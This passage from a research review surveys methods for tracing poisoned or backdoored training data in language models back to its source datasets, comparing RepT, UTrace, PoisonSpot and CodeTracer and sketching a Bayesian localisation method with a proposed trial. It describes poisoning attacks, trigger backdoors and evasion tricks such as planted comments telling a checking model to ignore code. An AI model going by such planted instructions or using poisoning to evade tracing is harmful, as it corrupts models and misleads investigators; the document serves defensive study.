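Clarke and colleagues' experiments suggest another problem, which nobody seems to have tested. Their German backdoor disappeared without the clean number lists. Poison Forensics keeps any cluster whose removal weakens the bad behaviour, so it could flag those clean lists as well as the poisoned ones.

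### Comparing representations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces representation gradient tracing, or RepT, for language models. A model converts text into lists of numbers, called *representations*, at each of its layers. For each training example, RepT creates a signature that combines the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarises the request, with a gradient showing how that representation would have to change to begin the response. It then ranks the examples by how closely their signatures resemble that of the bad output.

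The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on small datasets in which they had planted harmful or false examples. The table shows what share of the highest-ranked examples were planted ones, counting as many examples as the researchers had planted. The ranges cover the three models:

| Planted examples | Number planted | RepT | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 97–99% | 24–29% |
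| Backdoor with a trigger | 250 of 5,000 | over 99% | 5–8% |
| Wrong chemical symbol for silver | 100 of 1,000 | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| "Korea" in place of "Canada" | 100 of 1,000 | 88–92% | 34–45% |

In the backdoor test, the earlier methods did little better than the 5 per cent expected by chance. RepT can also highlight the words responsible. When a model wrongly gave silver's symbol as "Na", RepT highlighted "Na" in the training examples. An investigator could then search for that text upstream.

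These results are very good, but they come from small datasets with many similar poisoned examples. In one test, RepT took 22 minutes to trace harmful training examples for a 7-billion-parameter model. If that covered 5,000 examples, tracing through the Olmo developers' 9.67 billion documents at the same rate would take around 80 years on the same hardware, though many machines could share the work. An investigator also wouldn't know how many examples to flag, because the number of poisoned ones is normally unknown.

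Restricting the search to fine-tuning data can also lead investigators to blame clean examples. If the poison was in the pre-training data, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, RepT would still rank the fine-tuning examples, even though none of them was poisoned.

### Tracing contributors

An investigator often wants to know which parent dataset, rather than which row, supplied the poison. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar question for the case where several organisations train a model together, using cryptography to keep their data private, and one or more of them contribute poisoned examples.

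During training, UTrace saves compressed gradients for every example at a series of checkpoints. When the finished model makes a suspicious error, UTrace compares the gradients for that error with the saved ones. The score for each contributor is

score = average of the k highest values of Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(x))

Here z is one of the contributor's examples, x is the error, gₜ is the gradient at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The cosine is close to 1 when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, which means training on z would have made the error more likely. UTrace averages only the highest scores, usually the top 32, because a few poisoned examples would hardly affect the average over a large dataset.

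In the main image tests, there were ten contributors, of whom between one and four were malicious. The researchers set the threshold for an accusation high enough to keep false accusations to about 0.1 per cent. The share of malicious contributors that UTrace caught depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels (BadNets) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
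| False labels for a group of similar images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Subtle changes, correct labels (Witches' Brew) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Subtle changes with a trigger, correct labels (Sleeper Agent) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Attacks that leave the labels correct are harder to trace because the poisoned images closely resemble clean ones. But UTrace's ranking was more useful than its threshold. In the Witches' Brew tests, UTrace always ranked a malicious contributor first, even when no contributor crossed the threshold. The ranking may therefore be enough for an investigator deciding which parent to search first.

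Rose and colleagues also show why removing one contributor at a time can fail. If two contributors supply the same poison, retraining without one of them leaves the other's copy in place, so neither appears responsible. They prove this for an idealised case in which a model can fit the clean and poisoned data equally well. Changing the proportions of clean and poisoned data then doesn't change the best model, as long as some of each remains.

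Duplicates are common in dataset lineage because parents often share ancestors. Suppose a laboratory trains a model directly on C and D, and both contain a poisoned item from A. Dropping either parent leaves the copy in the other. UTrace's scores don't depend on the number of copies, so it should give both parents high scores, but it would not show that both copies came from A.

In practice, tracing by removal is less fragile than the theorem implies. Tools usually unlearn a contributor's data approximately instead of retraining, and in the BadNets tests this method ranked all the malicious contributors first, even when there were four. But attackers can exploit the approximation. When Rose and colleagues added random labels to the poisoned images, the average precision of the method's rankings fell to between 0.48 and 0.65, while UTrace's stayed above 0.99.

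UTrace works only if someone saved the gradients during training. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) also collects evidence while the model trains. It adapts *taint tracking*, a security technique that follows untrusted data through a program, to track how individual examples change the model's weights over time, and it flags high-risk examples for rejection. Investigators could not use either system on an older model whose developers kept no such records.

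### Finding the same behaviour in different words

CodeTracer, a system by Gao and colleagues, does not use gradients. It starts from unsafe code that a model has suggested. A second language model describes the unsafe behaviour and lists ways to disguise it. CodeTracer then searches the training files for functions similar to the unsafe code and selects the 500 closest files. That second model checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

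The researchers mixed 80,000 clean files with 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that needed several versions of each file. CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files in any test. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the flagged files cut the attacks' success rates from between 17 and 89 per cent to 3 per cent or less. CodeTracer also remained effective when attackers padded the poisoned functions with irrelevant code or added comments telling the language model to ignore those functions.

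CodeTracer's false alarm rate was under 0.1 per cent, but so few files were poisoned that most of the files it flagged were clean. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, it also flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones, which made up 56 to 78 per cent of all flagged files. These errors matter little to a developer who only wants to clean the training set, since losing 72 files out of 80,000 does little harm, but they matter much more to someone trying to establish who supplied the poison.

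CodeTracer doesn't examine the poisoned model, so it can't distinguish files that influenced the model from files that merely contain similar unsafe code. But for the same reason, an investigator could run it on datasets further upstream, which the model never trained on directly. It might find rewritten copies there that a text search would miss.

A match in an upstream dataset would be weak evidence by itself. If CodeTracer flags dozens of files in every 80,000 clean ones, most large code datasets will contain matches even without poisoned files. Someone would have to examine each match before treating it as a detection.

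### From a training example to its origin

The methods need different evidence and give different kinds of answer:

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | The item's text and access to the datasets | Datasets that contain the item |
| OLMoTrace | A bad output and an indexed corpus | Documents with the same wording |
| Poison Forensics | A bad output, the model and its training data | A group of training examples |
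| RepT | A bad output, the model and its fine-tuning data | A ranking of training examples |
| UTrace | A bad output and gradients saved during training | A ranking of contributors |
| PoisonSpot | Tracking throughout training | High-risk training examples |
| CodeTracer | A bad output and the training files | Files with the same unsafe behaviour |

The attribution methods trace poisoned examples only as far as the data used in one training run. Shan and colleagues rely on logs or other metadata to determine where the examples came from. Without such records, an investigator who finds a poisoned row in E still has to work out whether it came through C or D, and where it was before that.

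The next step is often to search for that row's text in the parents of E, then in their parents. If the datasets are public and the wording has not changed, this could trace a single bad output back to its entry point without any spread model. For example, the Omni-MATH test problems were easy to find by exact search in datasets several steps downstream.

Private and deleted datasets are the clearest obstacle. If A, B and D are unavailable, attribution can identify the row in E but not its earlier history. The graph can still limit the possible entry points, and searching C may help to choose between them. The same applies if a dataset's current release is available but the release its children used is not.

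Rewriting hampers text search more than attribution, because attribution works on the version the model trained on. Suppose the builders of E rewrote everything they took from D. RepT might identify the rewritten row in E, but the investigator would then have to follow the arrow back to D and look there for an earlier version with the same meaning.

Graph inference can also save money when a full search is possible but expensive. Tracing a poisoned item found in FineWeb could mean searching all of FineWeb's 111 recorded parents. If the same item is also in another dataset that shares only three of those parents and has no other link to FineWeb, a single entry point must be in one of those three or further upstream. The investigator could search those three first, and search the other 108 only if there was reason to suspect a second entry.

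## What would a localisation method for dataset lineage need?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of source localisation on the lineage of datasets or models. Zhan and colleagues review applications including epidemics, online rumours, cyberattacks, brain disease, supply chains and financial shocks, but not training data. In the nearest study, Li and colleagues followed leaked test problems downstream from a known source. Anyone tracing data upstream to an unknown source would have to build a method from parts that researchers have tested on other networks.

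### Combining the parts

The method would start from a lineage graph with a retention probability for each arrow. For each test, it would need the chance of missing an item that is present and the chance of a false alarm. It would also need a prior probability for each possible entry point.

Suppose the item entered at dataset s. A dataset built from affected parents stays clean only if the item gets lost on every arrow from them. If the retention probabilities of those arrows are r₁, r₂ and so on, the chance of this is

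(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

To find P(Q | s), the investigator lists every pattern of affected and clean datasets that could follow from entry at s. They multiply each pattern's probability by the chance that the tests would give the observed readings under that pattern, then add up the results. Bayes' rule combines this total with the prior. Listing every pattern is easy for seven datasets. For hundreds, the investigator could instead use belief propagation, or simulate the copying many times from each candidate.

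In the seven-dataset example, suppose that tests find the item in E and F but not in C or G. Every arrow has an independent retention probability of 0.7, the tests are perfect, and all seven datasets were equally plausible beforehand. Only A, B and D could explain both detections alone:

| Entry point | What must have happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | The item reached D, E and F, but not C | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1029 |
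| B | The item reached D, E and F, but not G | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.1029 |
| D | The item reached E and F | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Dividing each figure by the sum of all three gives D a probability of about 70 per cent of being the entry point, and A and B about 15 per cent each.

An item from A had to survive one more arrow (A→D) than an item from D, and get lost on another (A→C). With an equal prior, A is therefore r(1 − r) times as probable as D, and so is B. This factor is never more than 1/4, so D is at least four times as probable as either A or B, whatever value of r the arrows share. Estimating r more precisely would not change the leading candidate.

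Giving each arrow its own value could change the result. If the builders of D copied everything from A, and the builders of C used a filter that always removes the item, A and D tie. The Omni-MATH leak suggests that real values vary this much, since datasets with a direct arrow from that test set held between 3 and 97 per cent of its problems.

### How much depends on the prior?

An equal prior gives a huge scrape of the open web the same probability of being the entry point as a merge of two existing datasets. If scrapes A and B are each given five times the prior probability of any other dataset, D falls from 70 to 32 per cent, and A and B rise to 34 per cent each. A and B therefore move ahead of D without any new test results.

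Other changes to the assumptions have less effect. The table varies one at a time, and "outside" means that the item came from a source missing from the graph:

| Assumption | A | B | D | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15% | 15% | 70% | – |
| Scrapes are five times likelier entry points | 34% | 34% | 32% | – |
| Tests miss the item 30 per cent of the time | 23% | 20% | 57% | – |
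| The arrow B→G has a 50 per cent chance of being false | 13% | 27% | 60% | – |
| D may have an unrecorded parent | 10% | 10% | 47% | 33% |

Only the prior moves D out of first place, and it is the hardest part to estimate. Too few public poisoning cases have a confirmed entry point to show how often poison enters through scrapes, so the factor of five is only an illustration. An investigator could instead report the ratio at which the ranking changes. Here, A and B overtake D when a scrape's prior probability of being the entry point is more than about 4.8 times D's.

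Evidence about particular datasets could help set the prior. *Locating the Source of Large-scale Diffusion of Foodborne Contamination* (Horn and Friedrich, 2018) suggests using known risk factors, such as extreme weather or sightings of feral animals, when tracing contaminated food. For datasets, an investigator might consider how much outside material the builders added, whether strangers could edit it, and whether the builders checked downloads against published hashes. If D's builders added no new rows, poisoned data could have entered at D only through a fault or an attack during the merge.

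The prior also has to cover the number of entry points. In a four-node example by Ortega and colleagues, the inferred number of origins was one or two, depending on whether the prior penalised extra locations or extra time steps more heavily.

### Doubtful arrows and missing datasets

The system in *OpenDataArena* scores its confidence in each arrow by how clearly the text supports it and how credible the source is. But a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80 per cent of such arrows are correct. Someone would have to check a sample by hand to find out.

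With a checked score, a doubtful arrow is easy to include when tracing one item. If B→G has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and a real arrow would keep the item with probability 0.7, it can be treated as an arrow known to be real with a retention probability of 0.35. This shortcut fails when tracing several items together, because a false arrow carried none of them, so their outcomes are not independent.

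Zhan and colleagues describe the more general solution of averaging the evidence over all plausible graphs, weighted by their probability. If investigators instead settle on one reconstructed graph first, a few wrong shortcuts in it could change the answer without their noticing. Long chains of models would need especially wide margins. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 36.0 per cent of publishers and 24.2 per cent of users said that repeated fine-tuning, merging or compression obscured the steps in between.

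The last row of the table allows for a dataset missing from the graph by adding an unrecorded parent that feeds only D. This candidate has the same prior probability as the other datasets and also has a retention probability of 0.7. The existing readings barely help distinguish it from D, because an item that entered at either would reach the same tested datasets. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to ask D's builders for their records or look for the item in collections the builders might have used.

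Without this "outside the graph" hypothesis, the method would assign the missing parent's share of the probability to D. A broader version of the hypothesis would also cover a web page that several scrapers collected separately. The probability of an outside source is part of the prior, so it is just as hard to estimate.

### How should the method report its answer?

Naming a single dataset would be misleading because so much depends on uncertain assumptions. In the example, the top candidate changes with the prior, but the smallest set that reliably holds 90 per cent of the probability is A, B and D under both priors. An investigator could report that set without having to retract it if someone questioned the factor of five.

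Such a set is only as trustworthy as its prior. *Diffusion Source Identification on Networks with Statistical Confidence* (2021) offers a method that needs no prior. It tests every node as a possible source and keeps those that fit the observations well enough. If the spread model is correct, the resulting set includes the true source with at least the stated probability, such as 90 per cent, on any network.

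One way to measure how well each of the seven datasets fits as the entry point is to calculate how often poison entering there would produce readings at least as improbable as the real ones. The result is 100 per cent for D, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for A. All three are above the 10 per cent cut-off for a 90 per cent set, so they stay in. C, E, F and G drop out because poison entering at any one of them could not have produced both detections.

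A guarantee of this kind can be useless if the set is too large. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Source Detection on a Network* (2025) tested several ways of building sets that contain a chosen share of the sources with a chosen probability. On a network of 774 nodes, an earlier method called ArbiTree returned sets that included almost every node. The newer methods usually returned much smaller sets. But one also returned large, uninformative sets when it had to find nearly all the sources, because its neural network sometimes gave a true source a probability close to zero.

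### Which dataset should be tested next?

The table compares some options for the next test by the chance that the investigator, having seen the result, would then name the right entry point:

| Next test | Equal prior | Scrapes five times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 34% |
| D | 70% | 34% |
| Another dataset built only from A | 81% | 58% |
| A or B | 85% | 68% |

Although D is the leading candidate under an equal prior, all three explanations require it to hold the item, so testing D would not help distinguish between them. However, a clean result at D would mean that a test had failed, an arrow was missing, or the item had entered more than once.

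Testing dataset A directly is more informative than testing a dataset derived from it, since the derived dataset might have lost the poisoned item. But A may be a scrape that takes days to search, or one that nobody kept. A derived dataset that takes an hour to test could then be the better choice. The investigator can compare tests by how much they improve the odds of finding the source per hour or per dollar. After each result, they would recalculate the probabilities and choose the next test.

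The usual measure in this field is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the source. Zhan and colleagues describe its use for placing sensors. Mutual information ranks the tests in the table in the same order, but it also gives a positive score to a test that narrows the set of candidates without changing the leading one. Neither measure is reliable if the method has left out the true source, because the investigator will then use the available tests to choose between datasets that are not the source.

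### Tracing contaminated food

The closest well-studied problem is tracing food poisoning through supply networks. Contaminated food moves in one direction, investigators see only the far end of the chain, and the records are incomplete. Horn and Friedrich cite figures for 13,352 outbreaks in the United States between 1998 and 2008. Investigators traced only 37 per cent of them to a single food and pathogen, and fewer than 15 per cent of those to a specific point of contamination.

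Their method begins with a candidate set like A, B and D. These are the *feasible sources*, the places from which contaminated food could have reached every shop or restaurant linked to an illness. To rank them, the method models each contaminated unit of food as moving at random from one business to the next. If a wholesaler sends 30 per cent of its produce to one shop, a unit at the wholesaler has a 30 per cent chance of going to that shop.

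The probability of the observed illnesses, given source s, is

P(illnesses | s) = a(s, o₁) × a(s, o₂) × …

where a(s, o) is the chance that a unit from s ends up at outlet o, by any route. Horn and Friedrich calculate all these chances at once as (I − P_Q)⁻¹ P_R. The matrix P_Q holds the probabilities of moving between producers and wholesalers, P_R holds those of moving on to an outlet, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up paths of every length.

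Adding up all the paths to each outlet can change which source ranks first. In one of their examples, producer 1 sends half its food straight to outlet 4 and half to a wholesaler, while producer 2 sends everything to that wholesaler. The wholesaler sends 30 per cent to outlet 4 and 70 per cent to outlet 5. If one person falls ill at each outlet, producer 1 has a likelihood of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and producer 2 has 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Counting only the most probable path to each outlet would lower producer 1 to 0.175 and wrongly put producer 2 ahead. For the same reason, a dataset method should count both routes from A to E.

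The main real test was an outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany in 2011, which caused 4,321 illnesses and 54 deaths. Investigators eventually traced it to sprouts from a farm in the district of Uelzen. Manitz, Kneib and colleagues (2014), in *Origin Detection During Food-borne Disease Outbreaks*, had already studied this outbreak with a method that considers only the best single path to each place. Horn and Friedrich modelled vegetable shipments among Germany's 402 districts and from 50 other countries, then ran their own method on the cases known at the end of each week. The table shows where each method ranked Uelzen:

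| End of week | Horn and Friedrich | Manitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38th | – |
| 2 | 3rd | – |
| 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| 4 | 2nd | below 10th |
| 5 | 1st | 3rd |
| 6 | 1st | 1st |
| 7 | 1st | 1st |
| 8 | 1st | 5th |
| 9 | 1st | 2nd |

Health officials confirmed the farm in week 6, after most of the patients had fallen ill. The officials had earlier wrongly blamed cucumbers from a Spanish cooperative, which led to a $2.54 million settlement. A ranking that pointed to northern Germany by week 2 might have prevented that mistake.

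This result is encouraging, but it comes from one outbreak whose source the researchers already knew. The two methods also used different models of the food network. More importantly for datasets, Horn and Friedrich assumed that the contamination began with a producer rather than a wholesaler. The same assumption would rule out D in the seven-dataset example before anyone looked at the readings.

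Methods for tracing contaminated food often assume that people buy food in the district where they live. In *A Gravity-Based Food Flow Model to Identify the Source of Foodborne Disease*, Schlaich, Horn and colleagues (2020) estimated that in one German county about 70 per cent of groceries came from outside the shopper's postcode. Including shopping trips in the model significantly improved its accuracy in simulated outbreaks caused by a single retail brand. A lineage search could be distorted in a similar way if a misbehaving model were linked to the wrong training dataset.

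Datasets differ from food in ways that matter for the calculation:

- **Copying.** A box of sprouts goes to one buyer, so the probabilities of leaving a wholesaler add up to 1. Any number of curators can copy the same row, so each arrow needs a separate retention probability.
- **Shared routes.** Horn and Friedrich treat illnesses as independent because food from a large contaminated batch often travels in separate trucks. In the seven-dataset example, an item from B reaches both E and F through a single merge at D. Multiplying the separate chances gives 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24, when the chance of reaching both is really 0.343.
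- **Amount of evidence.** Thousands of people may fall ill in one outbreak, and each case adds information. Poisoned rows that reached a dataset in the same build may add little to one another.
- **Clean readings.** A shop with no reported illnesses may still have sold contaminated food, so Horn and Friedrich don't use the absence of reports as evidence. An investigator can search a dataset and repeat the test, which makes a clean reading usable if its error rate is known.

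Formulas for tracing contaminated food would therefore be poor ones to copy directly, but some of the planning tools could carry over. Zhan and colleagues describe a "traceability" measure that Lu and colleagues applied to pork supply networks in ten Chinese cities. It averages the uncertainty about the source over possible sets of contaminated shops, so an authority can calculate it before any contamination occurs. The maintainers of a lineage graph could use a similar measure to see where better records would help most.

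### A trial that researchers could run now

Leaked benchmark questions would make an easy first test, because their origin is known and they are harmless to handle. Li and colleagues found questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. Researchers could search every available dataset in the graph for these questions, give a localisation method only a few of the results, and check its output against the full results.

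Researchers could hide readings at random, but that would be an easy test. Real investigators are more likely to lack the largest and oldest datasets, so another version should hide those, and a third should reveal only datasets far downstream. Researchers should also make some readings wrong, for example by flipping them at known rates or replacing text searches with weaker evidence such as attribution scores.

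Researchers would then introduce errors into the graph. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing missing arrows, false arrows and missing nodes separately, since each changes the possible routes differently. For example, researchers could delete 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the arrows, then restore them and add the same numbers of false ones. Removing the benchmark itself would test the "outside the graph" hypothesis, because "outside" would then be the correct answer.

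However, benchmark questions always start at the top of the graph, so a method that simply favoured datasets without parents would appear to work well. Researchers could correct this with ordinary rows that a curator wrote or added partway down. If a distinctive row is in D but in none of D's parents, D is probably its entry point, and its spread through D's descendants provides another test case. Unrecorded parents would make some answers wrong, so people would need to check a sample. Builders may also filter harmful rows more heavily than ordinary ones, so retention probabilities from this trial might not apply to harmful rows.

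The method should have to beat some simple alternatives:

- **Nearest common ancestor.** This rule names the closest dataset from which all the affected ones descend. For E and F it picks D, the same answer as the full calculation with an equal prior, without using any probabilities. It ignores clean readings, and in some graphs several datasets tie.
- **Direct search.** With full access this will usually succeed, so the comparison is how many datasets each approach has to open, or how many gigabytes it has to read.
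- **Chance.** Horn and Friedrich compared their method with a random choice among the feasible sources, which shows how much of the success comes from the arrows alone.

Researchers should estimate the retention probabilities and the prior from some benchmarks and test the method on others. Otherwise the method could do well by learning where one set of questions came from.

The results should include how often the method identifies the exact entry point, how often it ranks that point in its top three, and how many datasets it inspects before finding it. The average error in hops is less useful for datasets. The results should separately include how often the method assigns a probability above, say, 90 per cent to a dataset that was not the entry point, because this error is most likely to lead to a false accusation.

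The most important figure is *coverage*, the share of cases in which the candidate set includes the true entry point. If a method's stated coverage is 90 per cent, its sets should include the true entry point in about 90 of every 100 cases. Researchers would also have to report the size of the sets, because a set that includes every dataset always has perfect coverage. They should report coverage separately for damaged graphs and for sources outside the graph, because a good average could hide frequent failures in those cases.

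Five benchmarks would be far too few to measure coverage. Thousands of questions from one benchmark share the same builders and filters, so they count as closer to one case than to thousands. Even if the candidate set were right for all five, the true coverage could plausibly be as low as 55 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that coverage was above 90 per cent would take 29 independent successes in a row, so the trial would depend heavily on the rows that entered partway down.
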